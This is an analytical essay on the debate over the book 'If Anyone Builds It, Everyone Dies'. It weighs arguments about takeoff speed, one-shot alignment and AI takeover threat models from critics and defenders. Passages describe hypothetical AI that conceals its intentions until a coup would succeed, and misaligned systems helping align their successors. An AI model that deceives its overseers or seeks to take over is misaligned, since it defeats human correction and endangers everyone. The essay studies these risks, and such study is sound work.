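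Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who thought the first two parts of the book very good, doubted the realism of its scenario for a different reason. He thought a company that discovered parallel scaling would probably try it on slightly more chips first and then a few more, if only for engineering reasons. He added that a company as careless as he expected wouldn't have fared much better even if it had scaled up gradually.

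Collier replied that the jump in the story matters less to her than the principle behind it. Yudkowsky and Soares write that companies will keep developing AI until "deep capabilities" defeat the "shallow tricks" that contain it. She thought these adjectives assumed the conclusion. Shallow tricks would fail against deep capabilities, but someone has to show that the tricks are shallow. Her opponent agreed that the book posits some level of intelligence at which the safeguards fail, but thought the arguments for such a level were strong.

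So the two sides agree that there is a threshold but disagree about whether to call it a discontinuity. A dam can fail suddenly even if the water behind it rises by only a centimetre a day. That isn't a discontinuous takeoff, because the water rose exactly as the trend predicted. On that definition, the book's argument doesn't require a discontinuous takeoff, but it does require a reason to think that people won't strengthen the dam as the water rises. Collier is right that a story can't provide that reason.

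### One try or several

Collier had written that if progress is continuous, "it follows that we'll have more than one shot at the goal." Harms, puzzled by this, compared superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers detect so late that there is time to launch only one mission. Engineers can draw on what they learned from building earlier spacecraft, but they still have only one shot. Likewise, people may learn something useful from a weaker AI that tries to take over and fails, but they won't have gained experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

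Whether lessons from weaker AIs carry over to the dangerous one is a separate question from whether anyone can undo a failure once that AI exists.

| | People can undo the failure | People can't undo the failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Lessons carry over** | Ordinary engineering | One try, after useful practice |
| **Lessons don't carry over** | Slow trial and error | One try, with little idea what to expect |

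Gradual progress mostly helps with the first question. It doesn't by itself make a lost war with a superintelligence recoverable, so Collier's "it follows" is too quick. But Yudkowsky and Soares need the bottom right-hand cell, and having only one try isn't enough to establish it. Engineers have often succeeded on the first attempt with things they couldn't fully test. Harms accepts that a long, slow period of exposure to weaker AI would improve our skills, as long as it doesn't lull people into false security, but he denies that it makes the goal easy to hit.

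Another commenter under Harms's post challenged the second question instead, arguing that only a rapid takeoff by a single system creates a moment when one company's mistake becomes permanent. Otherwise, the commenter expected AIs to take over more and more of the world's work in successive waves, with people correcting the faults of each wave in the next, as they did after Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, behaved strangely in 2023. The commenter compared this to genetic engineering. If the technology keeps improving, enhanced people will eventually outdo ordinary people at everything and gradually come to hold more of the good jobs and wealth, but nobody will ever build "the superhuman", who then seizes power.

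This is the most serious objection to the idea of a critical try because it disputes the idea's basic premise. But it is less reassuring than it first sounds, because the comparison ends with the enhanced people in charge and the ordinary people unable to reverse that if they dislike the result. Even without a single moment of failure, there may be a point of no return, and people could pass it without noticing. A reply made this point, adding that investors already had so much money in AI that critics cited the effect on the stock market as a reason not to stop, which had not been true five years earlier. Christiano's gradual catastrophes also involve a point of no return without a single moment of failure.

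Others asked what the commenter's position committed them to. Someone who rejects a sudden takeoff could say that a critical try never comes, because people will be able to contain every failure. Or they could say that it does come, but that by then people will have AI helpers and much better methods, so succeeding the first time will no longer be so unlikely. The commenter held the first view, while Collier's seems closer to the second.

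Bensinger uses an analogy to explain why slow growth might not help. A ruler says that his general can never stage a coup because he gives him only one new soldier a day. If a coup takes 3,000 soldiers, the army on day 3,000 is only about 0.03 per cent bigger than the day before, but the general can now succeed. His behaviour on the first 2,999 days may be a poor guide to what he will do next. Reading his mind would help less than one might hope. If the ruler sees him wondering whether a coup would succeed yet and trains him out of it, the training still has to hold once a coup would succeed.

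The analogy shows that smooth growth in strength can go with an abrupt change in behaviour, as Yudkowsky's concealment example had shown in 2021, but it leaves out the rest of the army. If other generals also get a soldier a day and stay loyal, 3,000 will never be enough. Collier made this point about AI when she called taking over the world a "two-place function", meaning it depends on the defenders as well as the attacker, so there is no fixed level of intelligence at which an AI can do it. She expected a wide range of intelligence levels at which AIs outdo human experts but still can't defeat humanity by themselves, partly because biologists had told her that the bioengineering in takeover stories would need many slow experiments. What happens in that range would depend on how people chose to respond, both on their own and with other AIs.

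The danger depends heavily on whether intermediate failures are reversible. Suppose the route to superintelligence has ten steps, each with an independent 5 per cent chance that alignment fails. If every failure is fatal, the chance of getting through all ten is about 60 per cent. If people can undo failures at the first nine, only the last step matters and the chance is 95 per cent. Dividing one leap into small steps doesn't by itself make it safer, since a single leap with a 50 per cent chance of disaster is as dangerous as ten steps with about 7 per cent each. Gradual progress helps if each step is much safer than that, or if people can undo failures. A hidden failure would undermine both conditions, because people might use a misaligned AI from step four to help align the AI at step five.

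### From today's methods to certain death

Shlegeris's main objection was to a gap between two versions of the thesis. Yudkowsky and Soares often say that everyone would die if anyone built superintelligence with techniques like those we have now, but they also state the title's version, which drops the condition about techniques. He thought that to get from the first version to the second, they need to claim one of two further things. Either superintelligence will arrive in a world much like today's, because weaker AI will have had little effect before then, or the world will be very different, but its years of experience and powerful AI assistants won't make enough difference.

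A sudden takeoff would establish the first claim, since the world would have no time to change. Shlegeris says this is roughly how he understood Yudkowsky and Soares's argument when he worked with them. He thinks they now rely on the second claim, and that the book contains almost nothing to support it.

Yudkowsky and Soares call a rapid, self-improving takeoff "decently likely". Suppose that means 60 per cent, and that such a takeoff always kills everyone. Being 95 per cent sure of extinction overall then requires putting the chance of extinction in a slower takeoff at 87.5 per cent, because 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.875 = 0.95. Near-certainty of extinction therefore requires either near-certainty about a fast takeoff, which they don't express, or a strong independent reason to expect that a slow one would also kill everyone.

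William MacAskill challenged them on the second. In a review posted on X, he complained that the book skips the crucial period between AI of roughly human ability and strong superintelligence. During that period, people could use enormous amounts of AI labour to help align the next generation, and would learn what the first superintelligences were going to be like. In his view, the question is whether people can align AI slightly below human level, then whether people and that AI can align the next one, and so on, rather than whether people could align a superintelligence today. He thought Yudkowsky was misguided in arguing that a gradual ramp-up has little value because people still have to succeed on the first try.

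Bensinger's *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doubts that progress will be smooth throughout. Trends in computing often hold for a few years before new ones replace them, and a smooth curve in test scores does little to predict when a particular dangerous ability will arrive. In response to people who rely on Christiano's views, Bensinger also notes that Christiano himself gives a hard takeoff a one-in-three chance. But he says none of this is essential to his argument. He compares a soft takeoff to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one, and says slower progress would help about as much as giving an alchemist ten years instead of one to turn lead into gold.

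His reason is that he expects almost no help from the AIs in between. Researchers today patch individual misbehaviours without understanding their causes, and he thinks people assisted by weak AI would do the same and mislead themselves about the results. An AI clever enough to find the causes would probably also be clever enough to notice that its own goals differ from ours. Yudkowsky had put this dilemma to Ngo in 2021. Bensinger also rejects the idea, which Collier had attributed to the authors, that work on present systems is irrelevant to superintelligence, and says instead that such work is insufficient.

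MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that the work would be insufficient, if that was the claim. The work would include what AIs of about human ability contribute, and any extra time people gain by keeping those AIs under control or making deals with them. He said that people he broadly agrees with put the chance of an AI takeover between 1 and 40 per cent, and that his own figure was nearer the bottom of that range. A commenter asked in return how MacAskill could be confident that the work would be sufficient.

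How much each side has to show depends on its conclusion. To argue that superintelligence will certainly kill us, one has to show that the extra help fails in nearly every case. The alchemy comparison assumes this, because nobody could make gold from lead by chemistry however long they tried. The claim that the world shouldn't take the chance requires much less. MacAskill is worried enough to call the present situation crazy, and he thinks the option of slowing down would be extremely valuable.

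Jakub Kraus, reviewing the book for Lawfare in December 2025, concluded that its central thesis remains unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually win, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI. Collier and Harms disagreed mostly about the second and third, and MacAskill and Bensinger mostly about the first and third. Takeoff speed is part of the third question, but it also affects the other two, because a slower takeoff gives researchers more time to find out how hard alignment is and defenders more time to prepare.

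Harms conceded more than Bensinger. He told Collier that the book doesn't prove that superintelligence would certainly kill us, that he would be surprised if anyone started it uncertain and finished it as confident as Yudkowsky, and that he and some others at MIRI are more optimistic. He said the key question is whether our skill at alignment will be good enough when the time comes, which isn't easy to know in advance. Mowshowitz also thought the authors were overconfident.

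The argument that a superintelligence built with today's methods would probably kill us doesn't need a fast takeoff, because it is about goals and power. For that conclusion the book drops the premise, as its authors say. The title's unconditional claim doesn't strictly depend on a fast takeoff either, but without one it requires that nothing people might do during a slow takeoff would be enough. The book asserts this more than it argues for it. A fast takeoff would make the claim much easier to believe, which is presumably why so many readers assumed the book relied on one.

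### Why they want a halt now

Takeoff speed has one acknowledged use in the book's case, as a reason people must act soon. The supplement's page on thresholds says that speed doesn't affect the outcome, but that a fast takeoff is possible. If AI might cross a threshold without warning, waiting until it is slightly better than every human at every mental task might leave very little time. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to watching early humans make fire and asking someone to wake you when they are halfway to the moon. Reaching that point took our ancestors millions of years, and the rest of the trip took only two days.

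They add that smooth exponential growth isn't comforting. If bacteria in a dish double every hour, the colony is invisible for a day or more and then covers the dish within hours. A dish that will be full at noon is 1 per cent full at about 5:20 a.m. This doesn't require a threshold, only a process that is quick compared with the people watching it. Ngo had come to define a fast takeoff in the same way.

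The book makes a severe proposal, suggesting that international monitoring should begin for anyone with more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024, which would cost over $200,000. Collier thought that proposals like this follow from a scenario in which a single AI improves its own code until its supply of chips hardly matters. Harms answered that he had never heard Yudkowsky or anyone else call chips irrelevant. If they were, monitoring them would make little sense.

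This part of the case requires only a realistic chance of a fast takeoff. Someone who put that chance at one in ten might still want the monitoring in place beforehand, since governments take years to agree on anything. But a person certain that takeoff would last thirty years could reasonably wait for better evidence and hope that it would also persuade governments. Such a slow takeoff would not affect whether the book's title is true, but it would make the argument for a halt this decade a good deal weaker.

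MacAskill shares this concern but draws nearly the opposite lesson. His best guess is that once AI has fully taken over AI research, one year will bring three to five years' worth of progress at current rates, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance to a much larger software explosion. He leans slightly towards thinking that faster progress *now* is good. The explosion would start earlier, when developers have fewer chips, and so would be slower. The public would also take notice earlier. A commenter objected that an explosion that starts slowly still gathers speed, and that an earlier start would leave even less time to work on alignment beforehand. Neither estimated the size of the two effects.
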